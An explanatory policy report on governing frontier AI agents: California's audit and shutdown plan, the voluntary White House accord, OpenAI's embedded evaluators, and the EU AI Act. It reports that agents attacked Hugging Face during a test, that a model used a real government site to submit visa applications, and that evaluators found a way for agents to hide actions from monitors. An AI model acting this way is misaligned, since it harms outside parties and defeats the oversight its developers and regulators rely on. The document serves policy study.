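Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators who worry that a laboratory won't let them back in, and she wonders what they avoid saying as a result.

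Auditors can face this pressure even when they charge no fee. METR and Redwood took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they needed OpenAI to open its records. Siegel-Singh wants governments and companies to pay auditors from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. A pool would remove the financial pressure, but an unpaid investigator would still have to stay on good terms with the laboratory, so the law would also have to guarantee access, as the November plan proposes.

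In an open letter in September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators also asked developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. If one group softened its findings to please the developer, another might expose it.

Wiblin acknowledges that there are too few qualified auditors to examine every laboratory in depth. If California requires audits before it has licensed enough IVOs, it may have to postpone its deadlines, as the EU did for medical devices, or license weaker applicants.

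The plan would also require developers to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, and would cut the usual reporting deadline to 48 hours. The deadline for an imminent catastrophic risk would be 24 hours, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The plan covers only catastrophic risk, so it excludes everyday harms such as the stray passport scan. Its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

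### Emergency shutdown orders

California has no power today to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model. Under the plan, the developer would be the first responsible for stopping it. Each developer would need a tested procedure, worked out with its cloud providers, for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. An independent evaluator would check the procedure, including whether the model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other computers.

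State officials could intervene if the developer had failed to act and they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. Their order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

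The argument for acting before a judge has ruled is that a late shutdown could lead to deaths, which would be worse than the money lost in a mistaken one. But hospitals and businesses that rely on the model might lose money too, as well as the developer. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure can limit these losses. For example, officials could cut a model's access to outside networks while leaving it available for other work.

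The Hugging Face attack suggests two limits on this shutdown power. First, officials can only act on a danger they know about, and before the attack nobody outside OpenAI knew about the warning signs. The power would depend on fast reports and on auditors who are present often enough to notice trouble. Second, even a willing developer may need days to comply, as OpenAI did in July.

A third limit is that a developer cannot recall copies it no longer controls, even if ordered to. According to Al Bayan, the agency admits it would be hard to disable models already running on independent servers. This applies to any model that people can download, such as the one Hugging Face used to analyse the attack.

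Parts of the plan predate the 2026 incidents. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models and undergo outside audits, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom vetoed the bill, but his executive order two years later asked for recommendations on both measures.

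### From recommendations to law

The legislature has not enacted any of the recommendations. Members could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with them on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra left out one proposal, which would let the state cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research.

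Becerra and the legislature have three ways to pass a law, and they differ mainly in speed:

- An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.
- An urgency law takes effect on the day the governor signs it, but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, though Wiblin expects the strictest rules to be harder to pass this way.
- A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

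The first option would leave developers under the current rules for all of 2027, including the 15-day reporting deadline.

### Whether one state can govern AI elsewhere

Developers could also challenge a new law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, that the shutdown power denies them due process, or that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders. The right to contest a shutdown order before a judge should help the state answer the due process argument. The argument about borders is harder to settle, because a lab in San Francisco may train its model in Texas and sell it to the consultancy in Dublin.

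States can regulate what companies sell within their borders, even when this changes how producers elsewhere operate. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. An audit requirement for models sold in California resembles that law. A worldwide shutdown order goes further, because it would take the model away from customers in Dublin with no connection to California. The state could limit an order to Californian users, which would be easier to defend in court but would do little about an agent attacking a company from a server in Texas.

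California's best argument is that several leading developers have their headquarters there, so it can regulate what their managers and engineers do at work. Illinois has no such headquarters and has to rely on these companies doing business in the state. The Illinois law may be safe from a lawsuit for now because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to sue, have supported it.

Other governments might welcome California's reach. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest AI companies to accept independent evaluations. Canada could then benefit from audits in San Francisco that it has no power to order. But it would need a right to see the full findings, which auditors would send only to California under the November plan.

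## The White House accord and voluntary federal oversight

Under California's November plan, auditors would send the state their full findings, and officials could order a shutdown. The federal government has asked developers for much less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, in which the companies promise to monitor their models and work with an outside auditor. The accord has no legal force, though Trump calls it "morally binding". His administration has also arranged voluntary tests and guidance for AI agents, and created a task force due to report in February 2027.

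### What the companies promised

The accord has four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The first layer consists of controls on models during training and use, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach would both have violated this promise. The other three layers are ways of checking the first.

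| Promise | Who chooses the checker | Who receives the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company, whose own staff run them | The board committee | The company fixes the problem |
| An internal team that tests the controls | The company | The board committee | The team makes sure that someone fixes the problem |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The company | The board committee | The board committee makes sure that someone fixes the problem |
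| An independent committee of the board | The company | Nobody outside the company | Nothing |

The accord does not define "independent" or set a penalty for companies that break their promises. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and keep the report private. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor calls for rules governing his own profession, so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones. He would benefit from such rules, but the experiment in Gujarat supports his concern.

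The fourth layer adds little at OpenAI, which had already agreed to an internal safety committee in its 2025 deal with California's attorney general. That committee did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

The four layers give government officials no role. The administration added one later, when Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the group but does not mention any power to punish companies.

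A broken promise could still have legal consequences under consumer law. California is suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading people about its safety testing, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. Such a case would be easier to make if a company had promised an audit and never held one than if it had promised "robust" controls and fallen short.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Competitors who do this risk breaking antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm also questions how far the accord will reach. The accord's text refers to every company that trains or deploys the most advanced models, but only six have signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made safety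 commitments at the White House in 2023, have not signed, and neither has any company like the Berlin firm that built the travel agent.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. He had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Clayton chairs the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior defence official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

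Its first case concerned Anthropic. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the incident.

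The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. According to Stan, its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he also said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The Force is considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that its current demand has little legal backing.

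At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter, put Michael in charge of designing an incident reporting system, and commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The Force's recommendations are due on 12 February 2027 if the 120-day deadline runs from that meeting.

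### Federal tests and guidance for agents

In June 2026, before the incidents became public, Trump ordered a voluntary system of government review for the most advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring thinks he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. Such a review might find a flaw before customers do, but developers can decline to take part. A review before release could also come too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test.

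The government has some experience testing agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent with OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where she was logged in, which for the consultant in Dublin might have included the airline's site and the company's mail.

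CAISI's name now refers to super intelligence too. On 16 October 2026 it published ten voluntary practices with two federal security agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) applies mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Several of the practices address what went wrong at OpenAI:

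- Limit communication between agents to the intended channels.
- Give agents access only to approved network addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway.
- Expect agents to find and exploit weak settings often.
- Verify that the agents are contained before restarting them.
- Coordinate with the affected parties, and notify the government.

Verifying containment could have mattered a great deal when OpenAI resumed its tests in July.

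The guidance defines an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The action doesn't have to harm an outsider or involve hacking, and an unauthorised payment could count. The misdirected passport scan might count too, although the guidance says only that its practices "may" apply to deployers. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions falls outside the definition, because the attacker instructed it. The hijacking that CAISI demonstrated on ChatGPT Agent would therefore be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

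The agencies postponed creating a common severity scale, so for now each company has to decide for itself how serious an incident is.

### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had made a stronger promise before they signed the accord. In September, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

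OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI laptops could not leave the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not reveal on their own what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Despite these restrictions, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the safeguards it uses, but the researchers have not verified this.

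On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
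| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |

The details of OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful, because its work resembles a consulting contract. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

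The evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. But they cannot read the staff's Slack messages, and Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects to both limits in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. The decision on 27 June to let a cybersecurity test continue, for example, might appear in messages between colleagues but not in a model's training data.

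Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alarm. Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the report, including evidence, but it may not cut material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer's terms.

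OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but complains that OpenAI left out Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from Altman's pledge, by giving it a weaker public promise to meet.

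### How companies kept earlier promises

AI companies made similar promises to President Biden in 2023. They agreed, for example, to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws. The promises were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) limited the promises that mentioned particular models to those more powerful overall than the company's best existing one. A builder could therefore connect an older model to payments and email without triggering those promises.

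In 2025 Jennifer Wang and her colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using detailed criteria and public information. The average was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Like the figures in the AI Agent Index, these scores measure disclosure better than conduct, but outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check.

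In the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), companies promised to set limits on the risks of their most advanced models, keep the risks below those limits, and assign staff and resources to the task. In 2025 METR found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published safety policies. Outsiders could compare a company's conduct with its policy, but each company had written its own policy and could rewrite it.

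In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. The exception applies when a rival is close behind, which is when a pause would have hurt Anthropic most.

Companies do sometimes slow down voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards. However, OpenAI did this after the attack on Hugging Face, when regulators in several places were already investigating, so it is hard to know whether it would have been as careful without that pressure.

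### Whether voluntary promises are enough

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. OpenAI announced its four evaluators 48 days after it signed the accord, whereas Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Companies may also share more with evaluators they have chosen. Reuters reported that companies worry evaluators could take secrets to a rival, and they can negotiate terms that reduce this risk. CAISI could study the design of ChatGPT Agent early because OpenAI gave it access.

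Clayton argues that existing consumer protection and product liability laws, and agencies such as the Justice Department, can deal with harm from AI. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compares AI to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and safety. Trump fears that tighter regulation would help Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints.

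Aviation is an awkward precedent for Clayton, because Boeing cannot opt out of government certification or crash investigations. Liability law also acts late, as the PIP case showed, and victims cannot use it until they know who harmed them.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, makes a related criticism. It says the voluntary investigations of recent incidents taught useful lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Compulsory rules can also have gaps. GovAI notes that, according to California officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

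The accord also does nothing about companies that refuse to sign. A signatory that spends months on safety may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, which gives it a reason to weaken its promises, as Anthropic did. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had similar trouble, and the accord has no provision for expelling a member. Voluntary promises seem useful for trying out evaluation methods quickly, but a poor way to restrain a company that sees an advantage in breaking them.

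### Federal pre-emption of state laws

These weaknesses would matter more if states could no longer add compulsory rules. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it (pre-emption). The accord cannot do this because it isn't a law, and an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state's legislation either.

Congress considered restricting state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national policy framework, asking Congress to override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome. The framework was still a proposal in July 2026.

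The administration can also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to do this, and the department announced it in January. In November the department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over this work and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits over AI. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). To block a state law, the department would still have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

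Crowell & Moring reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. Its effect on the states would depend on whether Congress set a minimum or a maximum standard. With a federal minimum, Illinois could keep its annual audits and California could adopt its shutdown power. If Congress turned the accord into law and barred states from going further, developers would no longer have to show Illinois officials the full audit report, and the public would lose its summary.

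## The EU AI Act: duties assigned by role

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns legal duties to each party according to its role, whereas the companies that signed the White House accord chose what to promise. Regulators can fine parties that neglect their duties. However, the Act's drafters wrote most of it before agents were common, and many of its strictest rules will not apply until December 2027.

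The EU has no framework specifically for agents, as Raji and Bashir point out, and its official guidance is brief. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the European Commission as saying that an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, because it usually has an interface. Two sets of rules can therefore apply to the same agent.

### Roles and risk classes

The Act calls a model developer the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can competently perform many different tasks. An agent builder is the provider of an AI system. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes.

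An agent builder's duties depend mainly on what the agent is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Most of its other duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and AI intended for sensitive uses in the eight areas listed in Annex III, among them hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

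The Act has a separate scale of duties for general-purpose AI models. Every developer of such a model has some duties, and developers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", have more. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Party | Trigger | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Any general-purpose model | Documentation, information for agent builders, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | August 2025 |
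| Model developer | Systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity, incident reports | August 2025 |
| Agent builder | Direct contact with people | Making sure they know it is AI | August 2026 |
| Agent builder | A high-risk use in Annex III | Risk management, testing, logging, controls for human oversight, registration, incident reports | 2 December 2027 |
| Agent builder | High-risk AI in a regulated product | Largely the same, through the product's own approval procedure | 2 August 2028 |
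| Deployer | A high-risk system | Following instructions, competent oversight, monitoring, keeping logs | Same dates as for the builder |

The trip to Seoul falls outside all eight areas. The Act would not require the Berlin firm to assess risks, keep logs or provide human oversight, although its AI travel agent can search mailboxes and spend money. EU data protection law still covers the passport scan. The example supports a criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues, who argue that an agent's risks depend on its tools and permissions, which may have little to do with its intended purpose.

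### The 2026 postponement

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a week beforehand because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. National Law Review warns companies against treating this as a broad pause. The rules for models continue to apply, and new bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images start on 2 December 2026.

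The Omnibus also clarifies a generous exemption for older products. If a builder sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the new rules begin, it can keep selling the same type without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. A recruiting agent launched in November 2027 could avoid rules that bind an identical one launched in January 2028. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long. Its duration will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new underlying model, or access to a new tool, as a significant change.

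### How a company changes role

Under Article 25, a company that calls itself a customer can still have a provider's duties. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the Dublin consultancy tells its AI travel agent to rank job applicants, the consultancy becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the Berlin firm stops being the provider of that version. The consultancy then has to test and document software it didn't write, so the Omnibus requires the original builder to share technical documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing.

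The Berlin firm can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Many builders will presumably put this in their contracts. The exemption seems fair when a customer ignores a clear warning, but it leaves the consultancy with a builder's duties but not the information needed to fulfil them.

A similar disclaimer might not protect a builder that expects high-risk uses. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft Commission guidelines on classifying systems. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would fail if the provider's other materials suggested that customers could use the agent for hiring.

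### A recruiting agent

Now suppose the consultancy buys a purpose-built recruiting agent from a Warsaw company. The agent runs on the California laboratory's model and looks up candidates with a Toronto company's background-check tool. The tool confuses an accountant with a namesake who was dismissed for fraud, and the agent rejects her application. Assume that the model poses systemic risk and that the high-risk rules already apply.

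| Duty | Warsaw builder | Dublin deployer | California laboratory | Toronto tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the agent | None before use | Tests the model for systemic risks | None |
| Human oversight | Designs the controls | Assigns competent staff | None for this agent | None |
| Logs | Builds the logging and keeps logs it controls | Keeps logs it controls | None for this agent | None |
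| Incident reports | Reports to the regulator | Informs the builder and the regulator | Reports serious incidents involving the model to the AI Office | None |

The Warsaw company must test whether its agent is accurate and robust. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these measures suit agents, because many of the tasks agents do have no single correct answer. For example, nobody can state the correct ranking of 200 applicants. A tester could at least check how often the agent attaches the wrong person's record to an application. The laboratory's tests would probably miss this mistake, since it arises only once the model is connected to the tool.

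The Warsaw company must also design the agent so that a person can understand its results, override them and stop the agent. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the consultancy to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers have no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures that the builder specifies. But Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the builder's instructions. The consultancy would find it hard to justify ignoring an instruction that a recruiter must confirm every rejection, though vague advice to "monitor results" would bind it much less.

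A stop button is also limited, because the recruiter has to notice the mistake before pressing it, and stopping the agent doesn't recall a rejection it has already sent.

The consultancy and the Warsaw company must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could show that the tool returned a record of fraud, but not why it matched that record to the accountant. Only the Toronto company's own logs could show that, and the Act does not require it to keep any.

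The Warsaw company must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its agent caused or probably caused it, and usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. Serious incidents include grave harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Rejecting many applicants because of their ethnicity would probably qualify, but a single case of mistaken identity might not.

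The consultancy must tell the accountant that it used a high-risk system, and she has the right to ask for an explanation of the agent's role in the decision. That could reveal the mistake even if nobody filed an incident report. As an ordinary private employer, the consultancy doesn't have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before using it. That duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions.

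### Tool providers and interacting agents

The Toronto company made the original mistake, yet it is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. Its main obligation comes from Article 25(4), which requires the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and help that the builder needs to comply with the law. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

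The Omnibus allows fines for breaches of this rule by "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator does not mention suppliers of tools, so it is doubtful whether a regulator could fine the Toronto company. The regulator could more easily pursue the Warsaw builder, which may have little power to negotiate better terms with a large supplier.

Gardhouse and colleagues think tool providers may be the hardest part of the many-hands problem under the Act. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises advanced AI, may publish model contract terms, but the researchers question whether contracts will produce enough cooperation.

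Agents that deal with one another add to the difficulty. If the accountant had used her own agent to apply, and it had sent the Warsaw agent an old CV, each builder could show that its product had worked as designed. The duty to report an incident depends on a causal link to a particular system, which may be hard to find when two agents caused the harm together. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information companies already have to report. This would help regulators notice patterns across many cases, but they would still lack any logs that nobody had kept.

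*Ahead of the Curve* (2025), by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of the non-profit The Future Society, argues more optimistically that the Act can govern agents even though its drafters did not have them in mind. Model developers, agent builders and deployers would share the work of assessing risks, making agents transparent, controlling them technically and overseeing them. *Regulating AI Agents*, which Oueslati wrote with two co-authors, builds on that analysis but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion.

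The hopeful view fits the recruiting agent fairly well, because its clear purpose puts it in the high-risk class. The travel agent supports the gloomier view, because its builder has few duties until someone uses it for hiring, and by then the builder may have opted out of the duty to help.

### Who writes the standards and checks compliance

The Act requires builders to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to technical standards. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, Europe's private standards bodies, writes these standards. A builder that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

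Academics and civil society groups can join the committee, but most members come from industry, partly because others lack the money or don't know they can take part. The Commission can issue its own specifications if the standard-setting process fails. Gardhouse and colleagues expected the standards in the last quarter of 2026. They also report that the standard on accuracy includes methods for measuring it but no minimum score, so the Warsaw company would still decide how many mistaken identities were acceptable.

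The builder would then assess its own agent. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, can require a notified body. For every other use on the list, including recruiting, the builder checks its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. AI in regulated products may need a notified body under the rules for those products. Self-assessment gives the builder more freedom to be lenient than outside inspection does, though outside inspection also has weaknesses, as the PIP scandal showed.

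A builder also decides which risk class its product belongs to, which can be hard even for an honest company. In a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. A builder can conclude that its product does not pose a significant risk even though it falls within an area on the list. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission wanted to exempt such builders from registering these products in an EU database, but the final Omnibus kept the duty with a simpler form. Registration helps regulators find these products, and they can then ask for the builder's reasoning and reach a different conclusion.

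The Omnibus takes a better approach to the few high-risk systems that both need an outside check and fall under the AI Office's supervision. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the work immediately if it performs badly. The company still pays, but this arrangement removes much of the body's incentive to please it, as random assignment did for auditors in Gujarat. It will probably affect very few agents.

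### The code of practice

Standards take years to write, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The EU therefore used a code of practice to explain how model developers can comply. Independent experts led the drafting, and more than a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society contributed over nine months. Near the end of the drafting, critics complained that several American developers had privileged access and too much influence on the text.

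The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance another way.

Lawyers disagree about how much legal protection developers gain by signing the code. Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with the code creates a presumption that the developer has met the corresponding duties. In the Omnibus, the European Union explains that codes do not create this presumption, although developers may rely on codes that the Commission has found adequate. The code therefore gives signatories useful evidence of compliance, but less certainty than an official standard would.

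Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always consider four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must test how a model behaves when it uses tools and takes a series of actions, which is much closer to how an agent works than a test of single answers. They must also consider whether models might collude or fail to coordinate with other AI systems. Outside evaluators play an important part in the assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, developers must restrict the model or withhold it until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

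The developer mostly chooses the tests and safeguards and decides what counts as acceptable. For example, the code mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents but does not require them. It also includes little on how to stop an agent. This flexibility makes sense while researchers are still inventing better methods, but the result then depends heavily on how well the AI Office can question a developer's choices.

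### What the AI Office can demand and fine

The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, it has also been solely responsible for most AI systems built within the same corporate group as the underlying model. If the California laboratory built its own recruiting agent, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise the Warsaw company's agent and the consultancy's use of it.

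For systems under its supervision, the AI Office can demand documents, data and access to the system. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also order a company to preserve evidence and have a system withdrawn from the market. These powers go far beyond the terms on which METR and Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the AI Office, and some countries require a judge's permission.

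Most violations carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies. If the laboratory had annual revenue of €20 billion, its maximum fine would be €600 million. The Warsaw company, with revenue of €10 million, could owe at most €300,000. Banned uses carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of revenue.

The AI Office can also charge a company by the day to make it cooperate. The limit is 5% of average daily revenue, so a laboratory that refused to allow an inspection of its recruiting agent could owe:

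€20 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 = about €2.7 million per day

Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office has only been able to fine model developers since August 2026, and most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues found that member states were still deciding how to organise and staff their authorities. A German draft law proposed 100 posts.

The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, spread across six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 200 people to work on the Act, half of them in the safety unit. METR has about 30 employees, who mainly study the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, but the normal budget process will determine the amount.

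The procedure can also be slow. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the office has up to four months to announce whether it will act. It can move faster on its own initiative, but hardly fast enough to interrupt an agent while it is running. The Act therefore depends on builders and deployers to stop agents in time.

### Reach over foreign companies

The Act can apply to the California laboratory even though it is outside the EU. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the law covers companies anywhere in the world if they place AI on the EU market, as well as systems whose results people use in the EU. If an American recruiter ran the agent in Boston and sent the ranking to Dublin, the Act would apply to that ranking.

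The Act is harder to enforce abroad. AI Office inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so to obtain records in San Francisco they would have to threaten fines or exclusion from the European market. Exclusion is control at the point of entry, and the EU would find it as hard as any shop or browser does to shut out a supplier on which so many others depend.

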